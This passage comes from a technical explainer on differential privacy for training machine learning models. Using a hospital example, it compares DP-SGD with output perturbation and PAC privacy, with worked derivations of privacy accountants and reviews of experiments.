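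More elaborate methods exist for calculations whose sensitivity nobody can bound. *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) explains that most of them still need a bound on some related property, and many of the rest need exponentially many runs. Researchers attack models trained with DP-SGD because measurements can show that a claimed guarantee is false, but failing to find a large effect from one record doesn't prove that none exists.

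### PAC privacy

In *PAC Privacy*, Xiao and Devadas (2022) use measurements to prove a different kind of privacy guarantee. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a phrase from learning theory. In the version most relevant here, the hospital starts with a pool of 10,000 patients, flips a coin for each, and trains only on those who get heads. The attacker knows the whole pool and the training method and tries to guess how Jane's coin landed. Without seeing the weights, the attacker is right half the time. PAC privacy limits how much the published weights can improve that success rate.

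The limit depends on the mutual information between the coin flips and the published weights, which measures how much the weights reveal about the flips. It is zero if they reveal nothing. If an attacker's chance of success is p₀ beforehand and p afterwards, and the mutual information is at most B, then

p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ B

For p₀ = 50%, a budget of B = 0.11 limits the attacker to being right about 73% of the time, the same limit as differential privacy with epsilon = 1 and negligible delta. Once B exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), the inequality allows the attacker to be right every time.

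To choose the noise, the hospital repeats the coin flips and the training many times and records how much the result varies. For a single published number with standard deviation s across these repetitions, it adds Gaussian noise of variance s²/(2B). The mutual information is then at most

½ ln(1 + s²/noise variance) = ½ ln(1 + 2B) ≤ B

For a network, the hospital finds the separate directions in which the weights vary, with standard deviations s₁, s₂ and so on, and gives direction i noise of variance

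sᵢ × (s₁ + s₂ + …)/(2B)

A direction in which the weights never vary gets no noise, whereas the Gaussian mechanism adds the same amount to every weight. A record that always moves the weights a long way still increases the noise, but a large movement that happens only with a rare combination of other patients' records hardly affects the noise.

This approach avoids one objection to average-case guarantees, that they require a guess about how patients are distributed, because the hospital creates the randomness itself by flipping the coins. However, the guarantee covers only the flips and doesn't hide whether Jane is in the pool. If the pool consists of everyone the hospital treated for one disease, an attacker who knows the pool already knows her diagnosis. The guarantee is also an average over all possible outcomes of the flips, so an unlucky set may reveal more than the average suggests.

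Xiao and Devadas tried this on the 24,790 weights of a neural network that learned to recognise handwritten digits from a random 35,000 of 70,000 images. Noise with a total length of 3.7, or about 0.02 per weight, was enough for B = 1 and lowered accuracy only from 94.8% to 93.5%.

B = 1 is above ln 2, so it places no limit on a 50/50 guess about one person, even though the result looks far better than noise of 29 per weight. Lowering B to 0.11 would take about three times as much noise, and the 93.5% doesn't apply at that noise level. The proof also requires a number of training runs that grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, which would be a serious obstacle for a network with millions of them.

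### Noise on weights and noise on predictions

Later work that adds PAC noise to released models has mostly covered simple ones. Sridhar, Xiao and Devadas (2024) covered clustering, support vector machines, principal component analysis and random forests. Repetto, Sheybani and colleagues (2026), in *PAC to the Future*, added cryptographic proofs that a server has calculated and applied the noise correctly for clustering, support vector machines and database statistics. Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier*, showed that the standard rule adds more noise than necessary unless the noisy output follows a bell curve.

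For large networks, the strongest results come from adding noise to predictions. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) does this for an image classifier with 36.5 million weights. The researchers drew 128 overlapping subsets of the data, with each record in exactly 64 of them, and trained a model on each subset. One secretly chosen model makes the predictions, and how much the predictions of all 128 models differ determines the noise added to each one it makes.

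On CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, the noisy answers were 87.79% accurate. Without noise, the same kind of model was 95.80% accurate when trained on half the data and 97.37% when trained on all of it. After a million queries, an attacker can correctly guess whether a given record was in the secret subset at most 51.08% of the time. Zhu and colleagues compare their result with 72.32% accuracy for DP-SGD at epsilon = 1, but DP-SGD produces weights that anyone can download and query any number of times.

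Accuracy stays high because the models usually agree. If all 128 give the same answer, that answer reveals nothing about which subset is the secret one, so it needs no noise. If they disagree, such a strict budget requires so much noise that the reply is close to a random choice among the disputed classes. Tightening the budget further therefore barely lowers accuracy, which was 87.90% with a budget per question 65,000 times larger.

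Using only 128 subsets keeps the calculation manageable but weakens the guarantee. An attacker who knows the subsets and learns whether a dozen or so other people were in the secret one can usually identify it, and so tell whether Jane was in it, without querying the model. Differential privacy protects her even from an attacker who knows every other record.

In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) extended the method to text by adding noise to the models' votes for each next token (a word or part of a word). With GPT-2-small, a small language model, they kept 74% of the improvement from training on the private text, and the same 51.08% limit held after a million tokens. But the system can still print what Jane's record contains, even if an attacker can't tell whether her record was used. When they made some of the models memorise a test phrase,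 the system produced it about equally often whether or not the secret model was one of them.

A hospital that wants to give away weights can have the protected model label public images, train a new "student" network on those labels, and publish the student. The student is as private as the labels because training on them is post-processing. Zhu and colleagues did this with 210,000 images from ImageNet, a large public collection, and the student reached 91.86% on CIFAR-10, with membership guesses limited to 50.49%. The hospital would need suitable public images and enough computing power to train 128 models first. DP-SGD can also use public images, and Zhu and colleagues cite a network trained that way that reached 94.7% at epsilon = 1.

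## Adding noise at each gradient step

To add noise during training, the hospital only has to limit how far Jane Smith's record can move the weights in a single step, which clipping does for any network. It doesn't have to know how far her record can move the final weights. But each of the 5,000 steps may reveal a little about her, and before 2016 the known ways of adding up these small privacy losses gave totals too large to guarantee much privacy for a neural network.

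### The algorithm

Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate described a simple version of DP-SGD in 2013, in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Differentially Private Updates*. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta followed in 2014 with *Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, which *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) credits with the first asymptotically optimal analysis of this kind of training. Abadi and colleagues changed several details and, more importantly, found a much tighter way to add up the privacy loss. Their version works like this:

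```
θ ← random starting weights
repeat T times:
    B ← batch that each record joins with probability q
    for each record x in B:
        g(x) ← gradient of the loss on x at θ
        g(x) ← g(x) / max(1, ‖g(x)‖ / C)           clip
    s ← sum of all g(x)
    s ← s + Gaussian noise, st. dev. σC per weight
    θ ← θ − η × s / b           b = expected batch size
publish θ
```

Each record joins a batch with probability q, independently of the others. With 10,000 patients and q = 0.01, a batch has 100 patients on average, with a standard deviation of about ten. Jane's record appears in about fifty of the 5,000 batches. Abadi and colleagues assume this sampling in their proof, but for efficiency they built their batches by shuffling the records and dividing them up.

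The next line needs a separate gradient for each record. Ordinary training software computes the batch average directly, so Abadi and colleagues had to add an operation to TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, to compute the individual gradients.

Clipping then leaves a gradient unchanged if its length is at most C, and otherwise shrinks it to length C without changing its direction. If C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1 and one of length 0.3 stays as it is. Many people also clip gradients in ordinary training to keep it stable, but they usually clip the batch average. This would protect Jane poorly, because a single enormous gradient could reverse the average's direction and change the clipped average by 2C. If the hospital clips each record's gradient first, one record can change the sum by at most C, and the average by at most C/100.

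The noise has standard deviation σC for every weight, so a higher clipping limit C adds more noise. But a lower limit distorts the average gradient, because it shrinks some patients' gradients much more than others'. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. ICLR Blogposts warns that choosing such settings from training runs without noise can leak information, so the hospital would have to count that choice towards its privacy loss.

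The algorithm divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size, 100, rather than the actual number of records in the batch. *Bridging the Privacy Accounting Gap in DP-SGD* requires this for batches of random size. If the hospital divided by the actual number, Jane's presence would change the divisor, which would rescale everyone else's gradients and the noise.

Finally, the algorithm takes an ordinary gradient step. The hospital can use a more elaborate rule without any additional privacy loss. *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Bu, Dong and colleagues, 2019) shows this for Adam, a popular rule that keeps running averages of past gradients. Those averages depend on the data only through the noisy gradients, so computing them is post-processing.

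A network can still learn despite this noise because patterns shared by many patients add up over the steps, while the noise mostly cancels out. With C = 1 and σ = 4, the noise on each weight is four times the largest contribution any patient can make to a step. Suppose the average patient's clipped gradient has a component of just 0.1 in some direction. A batch of 100 then pushes the weights that way by 10 per step, before the learning rate and the division by b. Over 5,000 steps, those pushes would add up to 50,000 if they stayed the same. The noise is as likely to push one way as the other, so it would add up to only about 4 × √5,000 ≈ 283. Jane's fifty appearances contribute at most 50, which is well below the noise.

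### Comparing the datasets at the same weights

Suppose training has reached weights θ after 300 steps. To limit what step 301 reveals about Jane, the privacy proof compares the sums of clipped gradients at the same θ on two neighbouring datasets, one with her record and one without. A record's gradient depends only on the record and the current weights, so the other 9,999 patients contribute the same gradients to both sums. The sums differ by Jane's clipped gradient if she is in the batch and are identical if she isn't. Because clipping limits the norm of her gradient to C, the sensitivity is C.

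This holds for any loss and any network. The loss can have as many valleys as it likes, its slope can jump, and nobody needs to know L or β. (If neighbouring datasets differ by a replacement, one clipped gradient leaves the sum and another enters it, so the sensitivity is 2C.)

The proof compares a run with Jane's record and a run without it at the same θ, though after 300 steps the two would normally have reached different values. Output perturbation was difficult because the runs can drift so far apart, so ignoring this drift here needs a justification.

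The answer is that differential privacy compares how likely the same output is under the two datasets. Let the output be the whole sequence of weights θ₁, θ₂, …, θ_T. By the ordinary rule for conditional probability, the chance of the sequence is the chance of θ₁, times the chance of θ₂ given θ₁, and so on. Dividing the chance with dataset D by the chance with dataset D′ gives

P(θ₁, …, θ_T | D) / P(θ₁, …, θ_T | D′) = product over t of P(θ_t | earlier weights, D) / P(θ_t | earlier weights, D′)

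For continuous weights, these are probability densities. In every factor on the right, the earlier weights are the same in the numerator and denominator. The proof takes one sequence of weights that an attacker might see and calculates, step by step, how much more likely it is with Jane's record than without it. It assumes nothing about where two separate runs would end up.

This argument requires noise at every step. Without noise, once the seed is fixed, each dataset leads to exactly one sequence of weights, and the sequence produced with Jane's record may be impossible when her record is removed. The ratio of that sequence's probabilities with and without her record would then be infinite. With Gaussian noise, every sequence is possible under both datasets, though some are more likely under one than the other.

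The drift still happens, but it reveals nothing more about Jane's record. Given the noisy weights θ₁, the gradients of the shared records are the same whether or not her record is in the data. Those records may amplify a small difference in θ₁ a thousandfold, but this is post-processing of a private result, which can't weaken the privacy guarantee. Her own record can affect later steps only through another clipped gradient with fresh noise added, and composition accounts for the privacy loss from each of those uses.

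In the two-valley example, the noise added at the first step can send the weight to either side of the hilltop, regardless of which way the one unusual record pushes it. The weight is then already noisy when it starts descending into a valley, and further privacy loss comes only from that record's clipped gradients in later steps.

By the same argument, the number of weights doesn't appear in the privacy calculation. Jane's clipped gradient points in one direction, and the noise in all the other directions is the same with or without her record. An attacker can learn about her only from the position of the noisy sum along that direction. Abadi and colleagues use this to reduce a step on any network to a problem about bell curves on a line. A larger network receives more noise in total, which may affect its accuracy but doesn't change epsilon.

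The proof shows that Jane is protected even from an attacker who sees the weights after every step, which is more protection than the hospital needs if it publishes only the final weights.

### The gain from random sampling

The last task is to add up the privacy loss from all the steps. Abadi and colleagues give an example with q = 0.01, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and a total delta of 10⁻⁵. At the hospital, these settings would mean batches of about 100 and twice the planned training time.

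If an attacker knew that Jane's record was in a particular batch, that step would have an epsilon of about 1.18 at a delta of 10⁻⁷. Adding this up 10,000 times would be absurd. However, her record is in only one batch in a hundred, and the attacker doesn't know which ones. Write P₀ for the probability of some outcome without her record. With her record in the dataset, the outcome's probability is at most

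(1 − q) × P₀ + q × (e^ε × P₀ + δ) = (1 + q(e^ε − 1)) × P₀ + qδ

because with probability 1 − q the batch leaves her out and nothing changes. Here the factor in front of P₀ is 1 + 0.01 × 2.26 = 1.0226, so epsilon falls from 1.18 to about 0.022, and delta falls to 10⁻⁹. A similar calculation covers the other direction of the inequality. The gain depends on secrecy, so the hospital must not reveal who was in which batch.

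But sampling also makes the noise proportionally larger, because the hospital divides it by the batch size of 100 instead of by 10,000. ICLR Blogposts reports that this roughly cancels the privacy gain from sampling, which matches the hospital's numbers. To get the same privacy from 10,000 steps that each use all the patients, the hospital would need a noise multiplier of about 394, which would put noise of 394C/10,000 ≈ 0.039C on each entry of the average gradient. With batches of 100 and σ = 4, the noise is 4C/100 = 0.04C, which is practically the same, and the training takes a hundredth of the computation.

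Even with sampling, simply adding the epsilons gives 10,000 × 0.022, or about 220. That is no guarantee at all. A better rule was already available. As Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, state it, k steps that are each (ε, δ)-private are together (ε′, kδ + δ′)-private with

ε′ = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

for any δ′ above zero that the hospital chooses. When ε is small, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. It does so because the noise sometimes makes Jane's record look present and sometimes absent, and these false clues partly cancel. Abadi and colleagues calculate that this older theorem, usually called strong or advanced composition, gives an epsilon of 9.34 for their example.

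### The moments accountant

Strong composition uses only the epsilon and delta of each step, so it gives the same privacy bound for any method with those two numbers, including some that leak much more than Gaussian noise does. Abadi and colleagues therefore tracked the whole distribution of how much each step reveals.

For neighbouring datasets D and D′ and an output o, they define the privacy loss as

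c(o) = ln( P[A(D) = o] / P[A(D′) = o] )

This is the amount by which seeing o changes the logarithm of an attacker's odds that the dataset was D. It varies with the noise, so it is a random variable. The formula for one sampled step, which Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela (2019) derive in *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT*, shows how little there usually is to learn. Let z be the position of the noisy sum along Jane's gradient, in units of C, after subtracting the other patients' contributions. Then

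c = ln(1 − q + q × e^((2z − 1)/(2σ²)))

When z = 0, the loss is −0.0003. When the noise alone reaches three standard deviations in the direction of her gradient, z = 12 and the loss is only about 0.01.

The logarithm turns the product of ratios from the same-weights argument into a sum, so the loss for a whole training run is the sum of the losses at each step. In the example, one step's loss has a standard deviation of about 0.0025. Over ten thousand steps, the total loss has a standard deviation of about 0.25 and an average of about 0.03, so most training runs would barely change the attacker's odds. Epsilon is larger because it has to cover all but the rarest outcomes.

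To limit those rare outcomes, Abadi and colleagues use log moments:

α(λ) = ln E[e^(λc)]

where E is the average over the noise and the sampling, and λ is a positive number. A large λ gives more weight to the outcomes that reveal most. For each step they take the largest α(λ) over all neighbouring datasets and all possible earlier weights. The moments accountant then needs two facts.

1. The log moments of the steps add up. The moment of a sum of losses is at most the product of the steps' worst-case moments, because each step uses fresh noise, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum.

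2. The total limits the chance of a large loss. By Markov's inequality, the probability that c is at least ε is at most e^(α(λ) − λε). Outcomes with a smaller loss satisfy the e^ε limit, and delta can cover the rest. The method is therefore (ε, δ)-private with δ = e^(α(λ) − λε), for whichever λ makes this smallest.

The example is simple enough to check by hand. When q is small, one step's log moment is close to

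½ × λ(λ + 1) × q² × (e^(1/σ²) − 1)

which is the main term in Abadi and colleagues' proof. With q = 0.01 and σ = 4, it equals 0.0000032 × λ(λ + 1), or 0.032 × λ(λ + 1) after 10,000 steps. Setting delta to 10⁻⁵ and solving for epsilon gives

ε ≈ 0.032 × (λ + 1) + 11.5/λ

Among whole numbers, λ = 19 gives the smallest epsilon, about 1.25, which is the sum of two terms of about 0.64 and 0.61. Abadi and colleagues got 1.26 by computing the moments with numerical integration, which includes the small terms left out here. For the same training and noise, the older theorem gave 9.34. With four times as many steps, the older theorem gives 24.22 and the moments accountant gives 2.55.

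Their Theorem 1 puts the result in general form. There are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for any ε below c₁q²T and any δ above zero, DP-SGD with sampling probability q and T steps is (ε, δ)-private if

σ ≥ c₂ × q√(T ln(1/δ)) / ε

If the hospital trains for four times as long, it needs about twice the noise multiplier for the same guarantee. Halving epsilon also requires doubling the noise multiplier. Strong composition would require a further factor of about √ln(T/δ), which is about 4.5 in the example. The theorem doesn't give values for its constants, so the hospital would use the accountant to set the noise for an actual training run.

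The accountant calculates epsilon from only q, σ, T and delta, so the hospital can work out its epsilon before training begins. Abadi and colleagues fixed the number of steps and the privacy settings in advance, because adjusting them in response to earlier results requires a more careful proof.

### Newer accountants

Few people still use the moments accountant in its original form. In 2017 Mironov turned the idea into a new privacy definition, Rényi differential privacy, which limits α(λ)/λ instead of epsilon and delta. Rényi accountants still add up moments at each step, but they use a better formula to convert the total into an epsilon. The original conversion treats any outcome with a loss above epsilon as a complete failure of privacy. Under differential privacy, delta only needs to cover the part of the outcome's probability that exceeds the e^ε limit, so an outcome barely over the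 limit should add almost nothing to delta.

A better conversion allows extra training, which gives *A Better Bound Gives a Hundred Rounds* (2020) its title. A later formula, which Bok (2026) uses in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, lowers the epsilon in Abadi and colleagues' example from 1.26 to about 1.04.

Bu and colleagues take a different route. The total privacy loss is a sum of thousands of small random amounts, so by the central limit theorem it nearly follows a bell curve. They show that deciding whether Jane's record was in the data is then about as hard as seeing one number and deciding which of two bell curves it came from, when both have standard deviation 1 and their centres are

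μ = q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1))

apart. In the example μ is about 0.25, and epsilon is about 0.94. The two curves overlap so much that an attacker who starts with a 50% chance of being right can raise it to only about 55% on average. Epsilon alone would allow about 72%, because it describes the most revealing outcomes instead of the average one.

When σ is well above 1, the term e^(1/σ²) − 1 in the formula for μ is close to 1/σ², so halving the noise roughly doubles μ. When σ is below 1, μ rises very fast as the noise decreases. Cutting σ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies μ by more than five, and most of the gain from sampling disappears.

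This Gaussian accountant is convenient, but its epsilon is an approximation, not a proven upper bound. Gopi and colleagues found that its epsilon can be well below the true one, so a hospital shouldn't rely on it to promise patients a given level of privacy.

Numerical accountants avoid both problems. Koskela and colleagues divide the range of possible losses at one step into a fine grid, compute the probability of each, and combine the steps with the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for computing the distribution of a sum. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer. Gopi and colleagues made the calculation much faster and proved upper and lower limits on its error, so the upper limit is a real guarantee. For Abadi and colleagues' example, the exact epsilon is about 0.95, slightly above the Gaussian figure because the losses are a little skewed towards large values.

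The choice of accountant can matter more when there is less noise. In one comparison at σ = 0.7, *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) reports an epsilon of at most 1.64 from a Rényi accountant and at most 0.61 from a numerical one. Both figures assume that each record joins each batch independently, and the paper shows that shuffled batches can be far less private.

According to Bok, numerical and Rényi accountants are both widely used, and software libraries such as Opacus and JAX-Privacy include them. Bok shows that a Rényi accountant can give a smaller epsilon than a numerical one when batches have a fixed size and neighbouring datasets differ by a replacement. Many researchers had assumed that numerical accountants would always give the smaller epsilon, since they keep the whole distribution and Rényi accountants keep only its moments. But in this setting a numerical accountant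 has to use a single worst case that covers every epsilon at once, while a Rényi accountant needs a worst case for only one moment at a time, which can be milder. If Abadi and colleagues' example used fixed batches of 100 and this stricter definition of neighbours, Bok's formulas for long runs would put epsilon at about 2.6 with a numerical accountant and 2.4 with the new Rényi bound.

Those figures are more than twice the 0.95 for the same noise and number of steps, mostly because replacing a record can change the sum by 2C. The hospital plans to run 5,000 steps with σ = 4 and a delta of 10⁻⁶, and it defines neighbours as datasets that differ by one added or removed patient. For this plan, a Rényi accountant gives an epsilon of about 0.81 and a numerical accountant gives about 0.75.

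## Comparing the two methods at the same privacy level

To compare the two methods fairly, the hospital has to use the same training plan and privacy level for both, then calculate how much noise each method leaves on a published weight. For a neural network, output perturbation needs about 145,000 times as much noise as DP-SGD, but nearly all of that difference disappears for a convex loss with the same settings.

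### A worked example

Suppose the hospital now has 60,000 records. It trains in batches of 600 for 10,000 steps, or 100 passes through the data, with a learning rate of 0.05 and a clipping limit of C = 4. These settings are close to those Abadi and colleagues used on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits. With σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, epsilon is about 0.95 by a numerical accountant and 1.26 by the original moments accountant, which we round to 1.

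In DP-SGD, each step adds noise of ησC/b to each weight:

0.05 × (4 × 4)/600 ≈ 0.0013

Independent noise draws partly cancel, so the sum of 10,000 draws is typically only √10,000 = 100 times as large as one draw. If the noise simply accumulates, the total in each weight is about 0.13.

For output perturbation, the hospital trains with the same clipping but no noise. The only limit it can prove for a network is the crude one, 2ηCT:

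2 × 0.05 × 4 × 10,000 = 4,000

At epsilon 1 and this delta, the classical Gaussian formula multiplies the sensitivity by 4.84, which gives noise with a standard deviation of about 19,000 on every weight. Because of clipping, training can move the whole weight vector at most 2,000 from its starting point, so the weights the hospital published would be almost entirely noise.

Changing the training settings doesn't help. Halving the learning rate or the number of steps halves the noise, but it also halves the maximum distance that training can move the weights, so the noise on a single weight is always about 9.7 times that distance. Limiting the weights after training doesn't help either. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of output perturbation that shrinks the finished weight vector to a length of at most R. Two such vectors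 can be at most 2R apart, so the noise is 9.7R per weight. The network that Abadi and colleagues trained on MNIST had about 71,000 weights, so the noise vector would be about 2,600 times as long as the weight vector, whatever R the hospital chose.

The 0.13 left by DP-SGD isn't negligible either. Designers commonly start a layer with 60 inputs, like the first layer of that network, from random weights of about 0.13 to 0.18. But the network can still learn. With σ = 4, Abadi and colleagues reached 95% accuracy at epsilon 2, compared with 98.3% without privacy. (They clipped each layer's gradient at 4 separately, and started with a slightly higher learning rate.)

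### The same plan with a convex loss

Now suppose the hospital gives up the network for a model with a smooth convex loss whose gradients never exceed length 4. Clipping at 4 then changes nothing, and DP-SGD adds the same noise as before. But output perturbation can use the convex limit of Wu and colleagues, 2kLη/b:

2 × 100 × 4 × 0.05/600 ≈ 0.067

The noise falls from 19,000 per weight to about 0.32.

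| Method | Most that one record can change | Noise per weight |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, any loss | 4 in each summed gradient | 0.0013 per step, about 0.13 in total |
| Output perturbation, network | 4,000 in the final weights | about 19,000 |
| Output perturbation, convex loss | 0.067 in the final weights | about 0.32 |

The remaining factor of about 2.4 is mostly a matter of definitions. In Bu and colleagues' Gaussian accountant, the separation μ for this DP-SGD run is close to q√T/σ. For a single Gaussian release, μ is the sensitivity divided by the noise. Fixing μ and solving for the noise on each final weight gives

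DP-SGD: ησC√T/b ≈ kηC/(bμ)

output perturbation, convex loss: 2kηC/(bμ)

where k = qT is the number of passes. The two differ by exactly 2, because the accountant's epsilon is for adding or removing a record, while Wu and colleagues' limit is for replacing one. If the hospital wants DP-SGD to cover replacements too, its noise roughly doubles to 0.27. The rest of the gap comes from the classical Gaussian formula, which is somewhat wasteful.

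At equal privacy, with a convex loss and the same definition of neighbours for both methods, it makes little difference whether the hospital adds the noise in 10,000 small portions during training or all at once to the final weights. The timing of the noise therefore can't be why output perturbation fails for networks.

*Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) reaches a similar result for a related pair of methods. One adds fresh noise to every gradient, as DP-SGD does, and the other adds fresh noise to every running sum of the gradients. With the first method, the accumulated noise grows in proportion to √n over n steps. With the second, the noise doesn't accumulate, but a record that changes the first gradient changes all n running sums, so the sensitivity grows with √n. The two error bounds are therefore of the same order. Both methods use gradients of limited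 length, so neither needs a proof about where training ends.

### Would a better proof close the gap?

Output perturbation would match DP-SGD's 0.13 if the hospital could prove that one record moves the network's final weights by at most 0.13/4.84, or about 0.028. The crude upper bound on that movement is 4,000, and the true maximum is surely much smaller. But when Hyland and Tople trained small networks to tell handwritten threes from fives, replacing one record moved the final weights by as much as 7.7, which is about 280 times the required limit.

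Their network and training settings were different, so the figure is only a rough guide. It suggests that a perfect proof would remove about half of the five orders of magnitude. The rest would remain because a single record really does move a network's weights that far. DP-SGD avoids both problems because it hides each record's effect on the weights before later steps can amplify it.

### What the example simplifies

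The example uses the classical Gaussian formula at the very edge of its range. An exact condition by Balle and Wang, which *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* quotes, works for any epsilon. For sensitivity Δ, it requires noise s such that

Φ(Δ/2s − εs/Δ) − e^ε × Φ(−Δ/2s − εs/Δ) ≤ δ

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. At epsilon 1 this lowers the factor from 4.84 to 3.73. The network then needs noise of about 15,000 per weight instead of 19,000, and the convex model needs 0.25 instead of 0.32.

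Every gradient after DP-SGD's first step depends on weights that are already noisy, so later steps change the noise left by earlier ones. Ignoring this is a larger simplification. Where the loss curves upward, later steps shrink the earlier noise. If the curvature in some direction is 1, each step removes 5% of the noise that earlier steps left there, and the total settles at about 0.004 instead of 0.13. Upward curvature also brings two runs closer together, so it reduces the noise for output perturbation as well. Where the loss curves downward, later steps amplify the noise. The 0.13 is therefore a reference value, and experiments are needed to measure the real effect on a network.

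The convex calculation also assumes that gradients are no longer than 4 before clipping. If the hospital has to clip longer gradients, the convex limit may no longer apply, because clipped gradients needn't be the gradients of any convex loss. Take a record with the loss (100x² + y²)/2 and a clipping limit of 1. At the weights (0, 10), the gradient is (0, 10), which clipping shortens to (0, 1). At (0.5, 11), it is (50, 11), which clipping shortens to roughly (0.98, 0.21). A small step then lowers y much more at the first point than at the second, and the two points end up further apart. Without clipping, a small enough step would bring them closer together, as it does for any smooth convex loss. Logistic regression with two classes and no penalty avoids this problem because a record's gradient always lies along the same line, and clipping changes only its length.

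### Experiments with logistic regression

Most direct experiments use logistic regression, where output perturbation has a usable limit on how much one record can change the weights. *Analysing Utility Loss in Federated Learning with Differential Privacy* (Pustozerova, Baumbach and Mayer, 2023) compares the two methods in federated learning, in which several data owners, or nodes, train models on their own records and a server averages the models. It uses 10,000 records from each of two datasets. Purchase-100 describes shoppers by 600 yes-or-no attributes and sorts them into 100 groups, and a dataset from the lending company LendingClub sorts borrowers into risk groups.

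With two nodes and epsilon 10, accuracy on Purchase-100 was about 30% with DP-SGD and 5% with output perturbation. Ordinary training on the pooled data reached 56%. On the loan data, DP-SGD lost about 10% of the accuracy and output perturbation lost more than 40%. Under a strict guarantee of epsilon 1, both methods lost nearly all their accuracy on Purchase-100.

Output perturbation did badly here, even though logistic regression is convex, because its sensitivity was high. Pustozerova and colleagues calculated the sensitivity as 2/(nλ), where n is the number of records and λ the strength of the penalty on large weights. With two nodes, each has 5,000 records, and λ = 0.0001 worked best in their search, so the sensitivity is 4. At epsilon 10, each node then adds noise of about 1.9 to each of some 60,000 weights. A stronger penalty would have reduced the noise but limited how well the model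 could fit the data.

If anything, this formula makes output perturbation look better than it is. It comes from work on two classes and feature vectors of length at most 1. With 100 classes, one record's gradient can be √2 times as long, so a valid guarantee would require more noise. DP-SGD may also have done worse than it could have, since it used batches of only 20 records. Abadi and colleagues got their best results with batches of about the square root of the dataset's size, which would be about 70 records for each of the two nodes.

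Output perturbation outperformed DP-SGD only once epsilon reached about 1,000, a level that gives no meaningful privacy. By then its noise had almost vanished, whereas DP-SGD still clipped every gradient and, on Purchase-100, did not reach high accuracy at any epsilon. The comparison at epsilon 1,000 is also unequal, because Pustozerova and colleagues used the classical Gaussian formula throughout, and the exact condition requires about five times as much noise as they added. At epsilon 10 the two formulas nearly agree, so the result there holds.

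Output perturbation also did worse with more training rounds. A node must add noise again each time it shares a new model, and Pustozerova and colleagues added up the epsilons from each round. With a total epsilon of 100, output perturbation lost 10 percentage points on the loan data after one round and more than 40 after five. Tighter composition would have reduced the loss after five rounds, but not the loss after one.

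Jarin and Eshete (2021), in *DP-UTIL*, compared five places to add noise in logistic regression, again with a sensitivity of 2/(nλ) and λ = 0.0001. One task was to predict whether a patient had COVID-19 from 18 facts about them. Without noise, the model was right 66.1% of the time. At epsilon 1, accuracy fell to about 57.6% with noise in the gradients and 52.8% with noise on the final weights. From epsilon 10 upwards, both methods lost little accuracy, and noise on the final weights did slightly better.

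On the CIFAR-10 photographs, output perturbation was the worst of the five methods at every epsilon below 1,000, and its accuracy in that range never passed 19%, compared with 37.5% without noise. Each photograph has thousands of input values, while each patient record has 18, so a model of the photographs has far more weights that need noise. This probably explains much of the difference in results between the two tasks.

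*DP-UTIL* and Pustozerova and colleagues' study share a weakness because both use a sensitivity for the exact minimum of the loss and a very weak penalty. Wu and colleagues' sensitivity limit for a fixed number of steps might have required less noise. But DP-SGD also outperformed their method on convex losses in *Gradient Perturbation is Underrated for Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (2019).

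*Training Differentially Private Models with Secure Multiparty Computation* (2022) reports an exception, in which output perturbation was significantly more accurate than DP-SGD at epsilon 1. Two data owners trained a logistic regression model on data from the iDASH 2021 privacy competition, and DP-SGD reached 69.77% accuracy. However, for output perturbation, the owners used cryptography to train one model jointly without showing each other their records, then added noise to it. For DP-SGD, each owner trained separately on its own share of the data. The result is therefore stronger evidence for pooling the records than for adding the noise at the end.

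### Does later noise cost less?

Jarin and Eshete contrast their results with an earlier study, which they say concluded that adding noise at a later stage reduces accuracy less. If that were true of neural networks, the hospital should reconsider output perturbation.

*Not one but many Tradeoffs* (Zhao, Kaafar and Kourtellis, 2020) reports that models predict better when the noise is added later. On real data, accuracy began to recover at an epsilon of about 100 with noise in the training records, 1 with noise during training and 0.1 with noise after training. But the paper lists only neural networks for noise during training and only Naive Bayes classifiers for noise after it. (One entry in the results names Naive Bayes with noise during training, which is probably a slip.) The difference between an epsilon of 1 and one of 0.1 could therefore come entirely from the choice of model.

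Naive Bayes is one of the easiest models to use with output perturbation. The version they used records the mean and standard deviation of each feature in each class, and treats the features as independent of one another. These parameters are simple statistics, like the hospital's average length of stay, so the effect of one record on them is easy to limit once every feature has a known range. A neural network's weights are learned by gradient descent, and the effect of one record on them is much harder to limit.

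The comparison is weaker still because they divide each private model's accuracy by that of the same type of model without noise. A Naive Bayes classifier that keeps 95% of a poor accuracy would look better than a network that keeps 90% of a good one. On any one model, they tested noise only in the data and at one later stage. The later noise reduced accuracy less, but this is not evidence for adding noise to the final weights rather than to the gradients.

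### Experiments with neural networks

Very few studies directly compare the two methods on deep networks. Jarin and Eshete tested networks with noise in the data, the gradients and the predictions, but not in the final weights, because they had found no reproducible method for adding it there. Pustozerova and colleagues left networks for future work, and Hyland and Tople didn't include them in their accuracy tests either.

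More recently, researchers have mostly taken the division for granted. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, calls DP-SGD the standard technique for deep learning. In *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure* (2025), Liu, Ji and colleagues designed a kind of noise that is smaller on average than Gaussian noise in high dimensions. They added it to the final weights of logistic regression and support vector machines, but to the gradients of deep networks. Researchers have little reason to run the missing experiment with the crude limit, because the noise would be thousands of times as long as the weight vector and the network would do no better than chance.

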